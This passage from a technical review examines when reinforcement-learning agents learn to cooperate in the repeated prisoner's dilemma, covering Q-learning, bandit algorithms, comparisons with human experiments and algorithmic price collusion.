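|---|---|---|---|
| Defect after DD | 130 | 114.5 | 114.5 |
| Cooperate after DD | 115 | 115 | 128.0 |
| Defect after CC | 150 | 150 | 137.9 |
| Cooperate after CC | 140 | 140 | 140 |

At first both players defect and earn 25 a round. Permanent mutual defection is worth 100, so each player's value for defecting after mutual defection (DD) falls from 130 towards 100. In round 19 it drops below 115, the untested value of cooperating, and both players switch to cooperation after DD.

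They now cooperate after DD and defect in the other three states. Bertrand and colleagues call this rule lose-shift, and Kasberger and colleagues call it win-shift-lose-shift. The players' payoffs alternate between 40 and 25. This makes defecting after CC worth about 125.7 in the long run, so its entry falls from 150 towards that value. After three such defections the entry is 137.9, which is below the entry for cooperating after CC, still unchanged at 140.

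From then on, both players cooperate in both states, which is the win-stay-lose-shift strategy. Each round of mutual cooperation raises the entry for cooperating after CC towards 160, so the players' preference for it only gets stronger.

Optimistic starting values make the learner explore, because it stops defecting once experience has lowered the value of defection below that of a move it has never tried. In the same game, with the same discount and learning rule, starting values that are too low block the path at different points. With Calvano and colleagues' first rule for setting them, defecting after DD already has its correct value of 100 and cooperating has 48, so the players defect forever. With their second rule, the value of defection falls below 104 and the players start to alternate, but they never go further because the value of defecting after CC stays above 104.

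Calvano and colleagues nevertheless found only minor differences between their two rules, probably because their learners began with a long period of random play that overwrote the starting values. So starting values matter most for learners that explore little.

Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that explore. If the learning and exploration rates are small enough, the players reach a cooperative rule with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The theorem is weaker than the paper's summary of it, because it counts both win-stay-lose-shift and lose-shift as cooperative, and two lose-shift players cooperate only half the time. In simulations with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds per setting, smaller learning and exploration rates made cooperation more frequent, and no run reached cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2.

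Win-stay-lose-shift was easier to sustain in the game used in those simulations than it is in the running game. It was an equilibrium there at any discount factor above 0.125, and the learners' discount factor was 0.6. In the running game, the threshold is 0.67 and the discount factor is 0.75. By the condition in the paper's appendix, win-stay-lose-shift stops being a best reply to itself in the running game once each player makes the wrong move more than about 2 percent of the time.

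Self-play is the larger restriction, as Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge. Players who share a table switch in the same round, so they both cooperate on the first attempt. Suppose instead that each player has its own table and only one has reached the numbers in the middle column. It cooperates after DD, the partner defects, and it receives 12. If its best entry in CD is 120, the value of cooperating after DD falls from 115 to about 113, below the 114.5 for defecting, and the player goes back to defection. Separate learners may still reach cooperation on a later attempt. Nobody has extended the proof to them, but Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners mostly played win-stay-lose-shift, though they kept changing strategies.

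### Slow learning and a long horizon

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated two learners with separate tables, all entries starting near zero. They used the payoffs T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. They varied the learning rate and the discount factor together and averaged 50 runs for each combination. Each run had four million rounds of settling in, then six million measured rounds in which the learners made a random move one percent of the time.

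Cooperation was high when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high. Short-sighted players, those with a low discount factor, still cooperated to some extent if their learning rate was low, but defected throughout if it was high. Ding and colleagues describe a low learning rate as strong memory because old experience keeps its weight in the table. All their agents remember only one round of moves, whatever their learning rate.

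With these payoffs, win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium at any discount factor above 0.2. But when the learning rate was 0.9, cooperation almost vanished even at a discount factor of 0.9. A discount factor well above the equilibrium threshold can therefore still be far too low for two learners to keep playing the strategy.

If the learning rate is too high, one accidental defection can make a learner stop preferring cooperation. In the running game, two win-stay-lose-shift players with correct values value cooperating after CC at 160 and defecting at 158.75. If one defects by accident, the player who cooperated gets 12 and moves to CD, worth 145, so the target is 120.75. At a learning rate of 0.15, that player's entry for cooperating falls to 154.1, and it now prefers to defect after CC. Because it then stops updating the entry for cooperating, the low estimate can persist until a random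 move tests it again. Only a learning rate below about 0.03 would keep one slip from reversing the player's preference.

In Ding and colleagues' game, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.33 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.18 at 0.5. A longer horizon widens the gap between the two values, and the wider gap tolerates faster learning. This is only a rough guide, since slips can come close together and the values are seldom exactly right, but it explains why the two parameters work jointly. (Meylahn and Schäfer build their prediction of which equilibrium dominates on the same idea, that small gaps reverse more easily.)

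Where cooperation was high, a lone defection by a simulated player usually led to one round of mutual defection and then back to mutual cooperation, as win-stay-lose-shift prescribes. When players learned faster or had a shorter horizon, they became tolerant of a partner's defection, and cooperation eventually gave way to always defect. Ding and colleagues suggest that this tolerance could be an early sign of a crisis in cooperation. That fits the values in the previous section, under which a player facing win-stay-lose-shift loses by cooperating right after a lone defection. Exploitation was most visible near the boundary between high cooperation and full defection, where one player often cooperated while the other defected.

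### How far-sighted a learner must be

The effect of the discount is easier to study without noise. In *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019) derived equations for learners that play infinitely many rounds between adjustments. Both players keep their behaviour fixed during each batch of rounds, so each learner's estimate of the partner is exact when it adjusts. The paper compares Q-learning with two related methods, SARSA, which values the next state by the move the agent actually makes there, and actor-critic learning, which keeps separate estimates of how good each state is.

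One test was a prisoner's dilemma in which the environment had two states. These states were not histories of play, and the agents did not remember past moves.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| One defects alone | 10 for the defector, 0 for the other | 10 for the defector, 0 for the other |

If the players make different moves, the environment changes state with probability 0.9. If they make the same move, it changes with probability 0.1.

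At low discount factors, all three kinds of learner defected in both states. Above a critical discount factor, they did better by taking turns exploiting each other, one in state 1 and the other in state 2. This can give each player an average payoff of 5 a round.

The discount factor at which that arrangement becomes worthwhile can be roughly estimated from the payoffs. Accepting exploitation in state 1 earns the player 2 points less now than defecting, but raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.9 of moving to the state where the player collects 10. This is worthwhile at discount factors above about 0.31. In state 2 the immediate loss is only 1 point, and a discount factor of about 0.14 is enough. As these estimates suggest, the actor-critic learners started to cooperate in state 2 at a slightly lower discount factor than in state 1. The exact point at which a learner switches also depends on its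 learning rule and its tendency to explore.

Far-sightedness was not enough, however. The learners found the arrangement when each began slightly more willing to cooperate in a different state, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. When all probabilities began at exactly 0.5, none came close to it at any discount factor. The equations are deterministic, so two identical players that start with the same behaviour stay identical and can never take turns.

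Barfuss and colleagues note that this game is more of a coordination problem than a cooperation problem. Taking turns pays 5 on average, more than mutual cooperation does in either state, so the players mainly have to agree on who goes first. In the running game, taking turns pays less than mutual cooperation, so the critical discount factor doesn't transfer to it. To study cooperation, the paper adds a second two-state dilemma that requires it. In that dilemma, sufficiently far-sighted learners came to cooperate, including from the even start, whereas learners who repeatedly played either state's dilemma on its own did not. The future mattered to learners in the two-state game because their moves could change the state they would face next.

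### When a network replaces the table

*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out that the table is limited because its entries are isolated, so what the agent learns about one state never carries over to a similar one. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that computes the values from the state. An update changes the network's weights, which can shift the values of all states at once.

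Recent designs add components to stabilize learning. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), each agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has its own network and estimates the value of the next state with an older copy of that network, updated every 16 rounds. The deep pricing agents in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* update their copies every 100 steps and also train on up to 10,000 stored experiences. Reusing old rounds keeps the learner from depending on the latest one, but those rounds reflect how the partner used to behave, so they can reintroduce outdated information.

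The 2025 version of Bertrand and colleagues' paper provides the most direct evidence on whether the tabular findings carry over to neural networks. Nobody can set a network's starting values entry by entry, so they first trained the network for 500 rounds against a partner that moved at random, which taught it to always defect. It then played against itself while the exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. On average across runs, the network moved from always defecting to win-stay-lose-shift, as the tabular learner did.

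The network first began to cooperate after CD, where it had been exploited, then after DD, and then after CC. It returned to defecting after CD only around iteration 6,000. This path differs from the one in the tabular proof without exploration, where the players never visit CD. Shared weights are a plausible reason for the detour, since raising the value of cooperation in one state can raise it in others.

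Zheng and colleagues' review describes a deep Q-learning model of a whole population in which a higher discount factor enlarged clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated. This agrees with the tabular results on far-sightedness, but the temptation to defect had little influence in that model, whereas it sets the thresholds in the two-player game. For two players, then, a single network controlling both sides reaches the same final outcome as tabular learning, but the exact conditions on starting values no longer apply. With two separate networks, one may try cooperation while the other still defects, a problem that a shared network avoids.

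## Cooperation among learners that ignore the history

An agent that cannot see past moves cannot reward or punish them, so two such agents always defect in equilibrium, however patient they are. Simulated learners of this kind nevertheless cooperate in many settings, sometimes for most of a long run, because both misjudge the value of defecting in the same way at the same time.

### Two estimates and no memory

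A Q-learner without memory has one state, so its table holds two numbers, one for cooperating and one for defecting. After each round it changes the number for the move it made:

new Q(a) = (1 − α) × old Q(a) + α × [payoff + δ × the higher of the two Q-values]

This is the memory-one update with a single state. With memory, cooperating and defecting lead to different states with different values, but here both moves lead back to the same state, so the discounted last term adds the same amount to either target. Even if the learner gives future payoffs a lot of weight, only the current round's payoff can separate the two moves.

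Suppose two such learners play the running game with a learning rate of 0.15. Leaving out the discounted term keeps the estimates in points per round. Both learners initially overrate defection.

| | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating | Next move of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45.0 | 36.0 | Defect |
| After 4 rounds | 35.4 | 36.0 | Cooperate |
| After 14 rounds | 35.4 | 39.2 | Cooperate |

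While both learners defect, each earns 25 a round and its estimate of the value of defecting falls. In the fourth round the estimate drops below 36, and both switch to cooperating. Each now earns 40 a round, which raises its estimate for cooperating. The estimate for defecting stays at 35.4, although defecting against a cooperating partner would earn 50. Neither learner discovers this, because each has defected only when the other did too.

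Exploration eventually corrects the error. Three exploratory defections against a cooperating partner raise a learner's estimate for defecting from 35.4 to 41.1, more than mutual cooperation can yield. The learner then starts to defect. Its partner receives 12 for cooperating and soon defects too, and the value of defecting falls again for both.

### Why the estimates stay linked

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) call this linkage spontaneous coupling. They analysed it by making the updates smaller and more frequent until the random path of the estimates became a smooth curve that differential equations describe. In their version of the dilemma, each player has two dollars and may put them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money always pays 2 − g more than investing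 it.

They proved that, for two ε-greedy learners that start with the same estimates, everything depends on the exploration rate. If ε is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g), both learners end up preferring defection from any start. Below that level a second resting point appears, where the values of the two moves are equal and the learners cooperate for at least half the time. Which of the two they reach then depends on their starting values. At g = 1.8 the critical rate is about two thirds, far above the 0.1 or less that is usual in such studies. (Two passages in the paper state the condition the wrong way round, but the proposition and the simulations agree that coupling needs low exploration.)

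The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so this kind of cooperation does not depend on how patient the learners are. For the running game, the same equations give a critical exploration rate of about 0.34. At ε = 0.1, coupled learners would prefer cooperation about 96 percent of the time.

The proof requires the learners to start identically. If they don't, the equations behave chaotically, and one learner may return to cooperation before the other and collect 12. Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations still showed irregular cycles of cooperation and defection, with roughly the predicted share of cooperation. They also found coupling outside the dilemma, in simulations where two advertisers could bid on any of three keywords. Bidding on all three was the dominant strategy, but in 18 of 50 runs neither advertiser bid on the other's brand name, which raised their expected payoffs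 from 0.3 to 0.6 a round.

They attribute this to the learner updating its value estimates for its two moves at different rates. At ε = 0.1, a learner that prefers cooperation cooperates in 95 percent of rounds and defects in 5 percent, so it updates its estimate for cooperation 19 times as often as its estimate for defection. The estimate it updates less often keeps a value from an earlier phase of play, when the partner was behaving differently.

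Updating all moves at the same average speed is sufficient to prevent coupling. A learner that does this learns the dominant strategy in any game that has one, whatever algorithms the other players use. If the strategy is only weakly dominant, the result also requires the other players to keep trying all their moves. Enough exploration also prevents coupling, so equal update speeds are not necessary.

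### Updating the move not made

A learner can update both estimates at the same speed, without exploring more, if it works out the payoff it would have received from the move it didn't choose. After mutual cooperation in the running game, it would move its estimate for cooperating towards 40 and its estimate for defecting towards 50. After mutual defection, the targets would be 12 and 25. The target for defecting is at least 10 higher in every round, so the outdated estimate that sustained cooperation cannot persist.

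Banchio and Mantegazza recount that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had already seen the effect in simulated price competition. Two sellers with a cost of 2 chose among 100 prices up to 10, and the lower price won the whole market. Sellers that updated only their value estimate for the price they had charged kept prices above the competitive level. Sellers that updated their estimates for every price, holding the rival's price fixed, lowered their prices to cost or just above it. Updating the estimates for every bid also raised revenue in the simulated first-price auctions of *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), to nearly the level of one-round equilibrium play.

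These learners therefore earn less when they know more about the game. A learner must see its partner's move and know the payoff table to compute the missing payoff. It then applies stage-payoff valuation correctly but still ignores how the partner will respond later.

Economists and computer scientists often judge learning algorithms by regret, which is how much more an algorithm would have earned by playing the best single move, chosen in hindsight, in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, each round of cooperation adds at least 10 points of regret, so a no-regret algorithm, one whose average regret approaches zero, must almost always defect. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) examines no-regret algorithms in pricing games. Two standard ones settled on competitive prices in runs of a million rounds, but the paper shows that the no-regret property alone does not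 rule out higher prices.

### How the learning rate and the payoffs decide

Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, studied learners without memory in the limit where they stop experimenting. The working paper, Dolgopolov (2021), gives the full argument. It omits the discounted term, so each estimate moves towards the latest payoff. Apart from exact ties, either both learners end up defecting, with estimates of P for defecting and S for cooperating, or both end up cooperating, with estimates of R for cooperating and P for defecting.

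The learners settle on whichever outcome is harder to leave by accident. Under ε-greedy exploration, that is always mutual defection, because leaving it requires both players to try cooperating in the same round. A player who tries it alone gets 12, which equals its current estimate for cooperating, so cooperation looks no better than before. In contrast, one player's experiments with defection are enough to end mutual cooperation. At ε = 0.01, both players try the other action in the same round about once in 40,000 rounds, while at least one does so about once in 100.

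Banchio and Mantegazza found lasting cooperation under the same exploration rule, which seems to contradict this result, but they studied a different limit. They keep the exploration rate fixed and let the learning steps become tiny, whereas Dolgopolov keeps the learning rate fixed and lets exploration vanish.

With Boltzmann exploration, where worse-looking moves are rarer, either outcome is possible. For two identical learners, cooperation wins if

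2 × [(P − q₁) + (P − q₂) + … ] < R − P.

Here q₁ is S, the value of cooperating when both players defect, and each later q is that value after one more accidental round of mutual cooperation. The sum stops once the value reaches P. The left side measures how unlikely the players are to escape from defection, and the right side measures how unlikely the first slip out of cooperation is.

In the running game, the first term alone makes the left side 2 × 13 = 26, which exceeds the right side of 15, so defection wins at any learning rate. If P were 18 instead of 25, the right side would be 22 and the outcome would depend on the learning rate. The left side would be 19.8 at a rate of 0.1, so cooperation would win, but 33.4 at a rate of 0.05, so defection would win. A slow learner needs a longer run of lucky coincidences before cooperation looks better. Dolgopolov proves that a low enough learning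 rate always leads to defection. Ding and colleagues found the opposite for learners with one round of memory, for whom slow learning protected cooperation.

The grim-trigger threshold depends on the payoffs T, R and P, while Dolgopolov's condition depends on S, R and P. Under that condition, cooperation can win only if the ratio (P − S)/(R − S) is below one third, and in the running game it is 0.46.

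The temptation payoff, T, stops affecting cooperation only in the limit. In *Cooperation-Eliciting Prisoner's Dilemma Payoffs for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao (2014) fixed the exploration rate at 0.1 and the learning rate at 0.25, set T = 100, P = 1 and S = 0, and varied R. Mutual cooperation occurred in 1 percent of rounds at R = 10, 11 percent at R = 50, 68 percent at R = 90 and 73 percent at R = 99. Dolgopolov's ratio cannot explain this rise because it is at most 0.1 in all four games. When R is far below T, a single exploratory defection makes defecting look much better than cooperating, and such defections keep happening when the exploration rate is fixed.

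### Bandit learners and the role of randomness

A multi-armed bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and usually rates each option by its average payoff so far. In *The Illusion of Collusion* (2026, first circulated in 2024), Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan had pairs of these algorithms play the prisoner's dilemma with no information that a partner existed.

Averages do not depend on the order of events, so the number of times each outcome (CC, CD, DC and DD) has occurred describes the whole situation. These four counts, which the agents cannot see, determine both players' averages. The averages determine the chances of each next move, and the next outcome raises one count by one. Play is therefore a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state.

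Whether cooperating or defecting has the higher average payoff depends on how often the two players' moves coincide, which Douglas and colleagues call synchronicity. In running-game points, a player's average for cooperating is 12 + 28 × (the share of its cooperative rounds in which the partner also cooperated). Its average for defecting is 50 − 25 × (the share of its defections that the partner matched). If the partner's moves are independent of the player's, defecting always has the higher average. If the partner matches both moves equally often, cooperating has the higher average when that rate is above about 72 percent. At 80 percent, for example, cooperating averages 34.4 and defecting 30.

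Randomness in the choice rule breaks up this matching:

- **Constant exploration.** Two ε-greedy bandits with a fixed ε never end up preferring cooperation. The proof extends to other rules that keep every move possible, provided that both players' probabilities settle down.
- **Exploration that ends.** Some bandits move at random for a set number of rounds and then commit to the better move. After one round of exploration, both commit to cooperation with probability 0.25. The chance falls exponentially with more exploration, and the paper's approximation puts it at about 1 percent after 50 rounds in the running game. If ε fades gradually instead, either outcome can occur.
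- **No randomness.** Two identical deterministic bandits always end up cooperating. They make the same move in every round, so each sees 40 for cooperating and 25 for defecting and never anything else.

When exploration fades slowly, Douglas and colleagues' rule of thumb is that cooperation is likely if (P − S)/(R − S) is below one quarter. This is Dolgopolov's ratio, and by this rule the running game should end in defection. Early rounds of mutual defection can help cooperation here, because they lower the average payoff from defecting. More exploration therefore lowers the chance of cooperation for bandits that commit after a trial period, but it can raise it for bandits whose exploration fades.

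The finding on constant exploration also appears to conflict with Banchio and Mantegazza, probably because averages and fixed learning rates weight new payoffs differently. In an average, a new payoff counts for more when the move is rare. If an agent defects 5 percent of the time, it updates its estimate for defecting less often, but each update moves the estimate further, and the two effects roughly cancel. Averaging therefore comes close to the equal learning speeds that rule out coupling.

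Cooperation between deterministic learners is also certain only when they are identical. Douglas and colleagues tested a common type, the upper confidence bound algorithm, which adds a bonus to the average payoff of any move it has rarely tried. When two of these had different bonus settings, 41 percent of 73,000 simulated games ended in cooperation. When one started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38 percent of 71,000 games did. Noisy payoffs also weaken cooperation. In a simulated market with an equilibrium price of 3, these algorithms charged the maximum of 10 when demand was predictable and less when it was noisy. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), most theory in this area assumes a dilemma with fixed payoffs, so the theoretical results may overstate how readily sellers in real markets would cooperate.

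### Players who value their own moves in turn

Learning from one's own payoffs does not lead to cooperation by itself. Jehiel and Samet (2000), in *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation*, studied players who attach a number to each possible move and choose the move with the highest number. These players are myopic, meaning they look no further than their next move, and they need not know who else is playing. Unlike players in the running game, they move one after another and see every earlier move in the current round.

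If the only payoffs are winning and losing, a player can learn to win with a very crude rule. After each round, the player replaces the value of every move it made with that round's payoff. Jehiel and Samet proved that a player who has a winning strategy will, with probability 1, eventually win every round. With more than two payoffs, this rule can fail. For example, one opening move might lead to a choice between 10 and −10, while another pays 2. A player who once chooses −10 may avoid the better opening forever. Even with occasional random moves, the player earns 10 only about half the time, because a single −10 overwrites the value learned from all earlier successes.

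Their main theorem therefore requires two changes. Each move's value must be the average payoff over all rounds in which the player made it, and players must try random moves with a small fixed probability. If everyone follows these rules and the stage game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, then with probability 1 they eventually play that equilibrium, apart from the random moves.

In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, that equilibrium is mutual defection. The second player keeps separate values for its replies to cooperation and to defection, so it learns that defecting yields 50 rather than 40 after cooperation, and 25 rather than 12 after defection. The first player then learns that cooperating yields 12. These learners are as myopic as the ones that become coupled, but the second player can tell which move it is answering, and the averages stay up to date.

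### What happens when one side deviates

Researchers disagree about what to call cooperation without threats. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that coupling is a form of collusion, because an observer could not distinguish its results from those of sellers who punish price cuts but monitor each other imperfectly. Douglas and colleagues call the behaviour "seemingly" collusive, because their agents have no information that they face a competitor. Both groups agree that forbidding pricing algorithms to react to rivals' prices would stop the algorithms that rely on punishment, but not those that cooperate without it.

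Whether defecting pays is a more informative test than whether the play is called cooperation. Suppose a learner has stopped exploring and values cooperating at 40 and defecting at 25, with a learning rate of 0.15 and no discounted term. Its partner begins to defect in every round. The learner cooperates for five more rounds, while its estimate for cooperating falls from 40 to 24.4, and then defects. With later rounds discounted at δ = 0.75, the partner's defection is worth 176 points, compared with 160 for continued cooperation and 125 for defecting against grim trigger. The learner reacts too slowly to deter the partner. If the partner then returns to cooperation, the learner earns 50 for defecting and has even less reason to stop. The earlier play was therefore not cooperation in the sense used in repeated-game theory, although both players earned the cooperative payoff.

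A better-informed partner can end cooperation without gaining from it. If one of two coupled learners starts updating its value estimates for both moves, it will learn to defect whatever the other does, by Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem. The other learner then faces a constant defector and learns to defect too, so both finish at 25.

A partner that understands the learning rule can do much better against the same learner by mixing defection with just enough cooperation to keep the learner's estimate for cooperating above 25. If the learning rate is small, the partner could do this by cooperating in about 46 percent of rounds. It would then average about 45 points, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, while the learner would average about 25, no more than it would get from mutual defection. A learner that still explored would sometimes get 50 for defecting, which would raise its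 estimate for defecting, and the partner would have to spend some rounds in mutual defection to lower that estimate again.

Computer scientists have studied such manipulation in more general games. According to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), Deng and colleagues showed in 2019 that a strategic player can earn more by exploiting some no-regret learners than by committing to a strategy in advance. Learners resist this if they have no swap regret, a stricter standard which means they could not have gained by replacing every use of one move with another. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a learner avoids exploitation by almost always defecting.

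## The strategies learners arrive at, and how they punish and forgive

A Q-learner that remembers one round can respond to a defection by defecting, which the memoryless learners could not do. But pairs of Q-learners with this memory often settle on always defecting, and most of the cooperative rules they learn are ones that people rarely use.

### Twelve versions of the dilemma

Kasberger and colleagues combined three values of the reward R (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors (0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95) and trained 1,000 new pairs of Q-learners in each of the twelve settings. In the baseline, the learners remembered one round and had a learning rate of 0.15. Their exploration rate shrank towards zero, slowly enough that random moves alone would visit each table entry about 20 times on average. Training ended once neither learner's preferred moves had changed for 100 million rounds,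 or after a billion rounds. The researchers then stopped all learning and exploration and measured cooperation over 1,000 more rounds.

The human comparison used earlier laboratory data for eight settings and new data for the other four (R of 40 or 48 with δ of 0.90 or 0.95), collected from 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. These participants played up to 15 supergames and changed partners after each one, within groups of ten. One supergame picked at random determined their pay. Unlike payment for one random round, this leaves the incentives within a supergame unchanged for a risk-neutral player.

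Each cell below gives the percentage of cooperative moves, first for the Q-learners and then for people.

| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.50 | 0.0 / 8.2 | 0.0 / 20.8 | 2.8 / 45.1 |
| δ = 0.75 | 0.0 / 18.5 | 0.4 / 59.6 | 31.1 / 68.2 |
| δ = 0.90 | 9.0 / 36.4 | 39.1 / 79.7 | 66.1 / 88.9 |
| δ = 0.95 | 37.8 / 51.6 | 55.4 / 82.5 | 60.0 / 87.8 |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve settings, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest in the running game (R = 40, δ = 0.75), where people cooperated in 59.63 percent of moves and the algorithms in 0.35 percent. Both groups generally cooperated more when R or δ was higher. But the algorithms never cooperated in three settings, including two where cooperating through grim trigger is an equilibrium.

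The comparison is uneven because the algorithms' figures describe fully trained players, while the human averages include supergames in which people were still learning. At R = 48 and δ = 0.90, people cooperated 73 percent of the time in their first supergame and 99 percent in their last, so the averages understate how much experienced people cooperate in that setting. People also come to the laboratory with a lifetime of practice at cooperating, whereas a Q-learner starts with none.

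More exploration gave the algorithms better information about the game and pushed cooperation towards the extremes. When the expected number of random visits to each table entry rose from 20 to 1,000, the algorithms went from cooperating less than people to cooperating slightly more in the most favourable settings: 85 percent of the time at R = 40 and δ = 0.95, and 91 percent at R = 48. With two rounds of memory as well, they reached 97 and 100 percent. But the same increase in exploration eliminated cooperation in the running game and cut it from 39 to about 20 percent at R = 40 and δ = 0.90.

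### Which rules they learn

When learners remembered one round, the researchers could read each learner's strategy directly from its table. The percentages below are for the baseline learners and leave out strategies that fit none of the five names.

| Setting | Always defect | Win-shift-lose-shift | Win-stay-lose-shift | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 40, δ = 0.75 | 98.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
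| R = 40, δ = 0.90 | 43.1 | 7.2 | 18.4 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| R = 40, δ = 0.95 | 23.4 | 8.9 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| R = 48, δ = 0.75 | 47.2 | 37.8 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| R = 48, δ = 0.90 | 3.3 | 56.2 | 15.3 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| R = 48, δ = 0.95 | 3.1 | 64.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 7.1 |

Grim trigger's share of learners was zero in every setting, partly because Kasberger and colleagues counted a learner as always defecting if its table matched grim trigger but it had ended training outside mutual cooperation. Such learners, which were fairly common, defect forever.

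The thin margin of win-stay-lose-shift can't fully explain the near-total defection in the running game. Under that rule, a learner who defects after mutual cooperation ends up only 1.25 points worse off than one who cooperates. At R = 48 with the same δ, the difference is over 15 points, yet fewer than 5 percent of learners adopted the rule.

Researchers can't read a person's strategy from a table, so they estimate which mix of known strategies, allowing for occasional mistakes, best fits the observed moves. In the four new human settings, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their variants accounted for 83 to 95 percent of play. Win-stay-lose-shift and win-shift-lose-shift did not appear. Lenient strategies, which punish only after more than one defection, made up between 43 and 63 percent of the estimated play. A learner that remembers only one round can't represent such a strategy, because it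 can't count defections.

Longer memory did little to close the gap at the baseline level of exploration. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, cooperation fell from 60 percent with one round of memory to 49 percent with two and 46 percent with three. With two rounds, the most common rule was a slower version of win-shift-lose-shift that cooperates only after two rounds of mutual defection, so a pair using it cooperates in one round out of three. A version of win-stay-lose-shift with two rounds of punishment stayed below 5 percent in every setting. This weakens the expectation that Ueda's all-or-none strategy, a close relative, should be easier to learn because of its larger penalty for defecting.

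### Why win-shift-lose-shift survives

At R = 48, raising δ from 0.90 to 0.95 unexpectedly lowered cooperation from 66 to 60 percent. This happened because more learners adopted win-shift-lose-shift, and two players using that rule cooperate only in every second round.

The rule is not an equilibrium, but at R = 48 the mistake is tiny. Suppose that both players have just defected and δ is 0.95. Following the rule pays 48, then 25, then 48 again, and is worth

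(48 + 0.95 × 25) / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 736.

If one player defects instead, it collects 50 and its later payoffs stay the same. It therefore gains T − R = 2 points, less than 0.3 percent of the total. Even a player that deviated in every cycle would raise its total only to about 756.

The learner misses this gain because its estimates for the two moves depend on different table entries. Cooperating after mutual defection leads to state CC, while defecting leads to DC. Both states are followed by mutual defection, so defecting in either is worth about 724. The learner visits CC every second round, but it reaches DC only when one of the players makes a random move. If its estimate for DC is 2.2 points too low, the learner rates cooperating after mutual defection above defecting.

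The estimate for DC could easily be that far off. While both players were still defecting all the time, the correct value of defecting in DC was 500, and at a learning rate of 0.15 it takes 29 updates to bring the estimate from 500 to within 2.1 points of 724. At R = 40, the deviation gains 10 points, a larger error is needed to hide it, and 17 updates suffice. The difference fits the observed shares of win-shift-lose-shift at δ = 0.95, which were 64 percent at R = 48 and 9 percent at R = 40. (Bertrand and colleagues' proof explains how learners can arrive at the rule in the first place.)

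If missing experience sustains win-shift-lose-shift, more exploration should make it rarer. When Kasberger and colleagues kept the exploration rate at 5 percent or higher, the rule did become rarer, though it didn't disappear, and cooperation at R = 48 and δ = 0.95 rose to 92 percent. With more exploration during training, win-stay-lose-shift became the most common rule in the four settings with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.90. Changing the starting values had less effect. Five alternatives produced roughly the same mix of rules, although cooperation at R = 40 and δ = 0.95 varied between 55 and 71 percent.

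At R = 32 and δ = 0.95, 92 percent of the learners that explored most ended up always defecting. Win-stay-lose-shift isn't an equilibrium at R = 32 for any δ, because it fails the condition T + P < 2R. Kasberger and colleagues mistakenly regard it as one at these values, which is why they find the result notable.

In the four most favourable settings, about 70 percent of learners with a learning rate of 0.05 always defected, compared with about 20 percent at higher rates. This seems to contradict Ding and colleagues, who found that slow learning protects cooperation. The likely reason is that exploration fades here, whereas Ding and colleagues' learners kept exploring for millions of rounds. After 20 updates at a rate of 0.05, an entry still carries 36 percent of its starting value.

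### New partners

In the results above, each learner kept the same partner throughout training. Kasberger and colleagues also trained learners in groups of ten and rematched them at random after every supergame, as in the human sessions. Cooperation then stayed below 10 percent except at δ = 0.95 with R of 40 or 48. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. In 2024, they had reported without qualification that algorithms hardly ever choose grim trigger, but in the 2026 version they limit that finding to fixed partners.

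The payoffs may explain why grim trigger does better among strangers. Against a partner who always defects, both win-stay-lose-shift and win-shift-lose-shift cooperate every second round and lose 13 points each time, while grim trigger loses 13 points only once. A new supergame also ends grim trigger's punishment, so the players can cooperate again. But new supergames alone are not enough, because when the same two learners played many separate supergames together, cooperation rates hardly changed and the two shifting rules still led. The mixture of partners therefore seems to matter more, although groups of ten also trained for longer, and Kasberger and colleagues leave open how much that contributed.

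The groups of ten are the fairer comparison with people, and the gap in cooperation is larger there. At R = 48 and δ = 0.90, people cooperated 89 percent of the time, while the rematched algorithms cooperated less than 10 percent of the time.

### A forced price cut

Work on pricing first drew attention to the question of what learned punishment amounts to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers, each choosing among 15 prices that ranged from just below the competitive level to just above what a monopolist would charge. Each seller was a Q-learner that remembered both prices from the previous period, which gave it 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries, compared with eight entries in the dilemma. The discount factor was 0.95. Nobody instructed the sellers to collude, and they could not communicate.

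In the setting the paper examines most closely, the sellers captured 85 percent of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. Calvano and colleagues define collusion as requiring a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each seller a reason to keep its price high. High profits alone are not enough to show collusion, because sellers may also charge high prices when they have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

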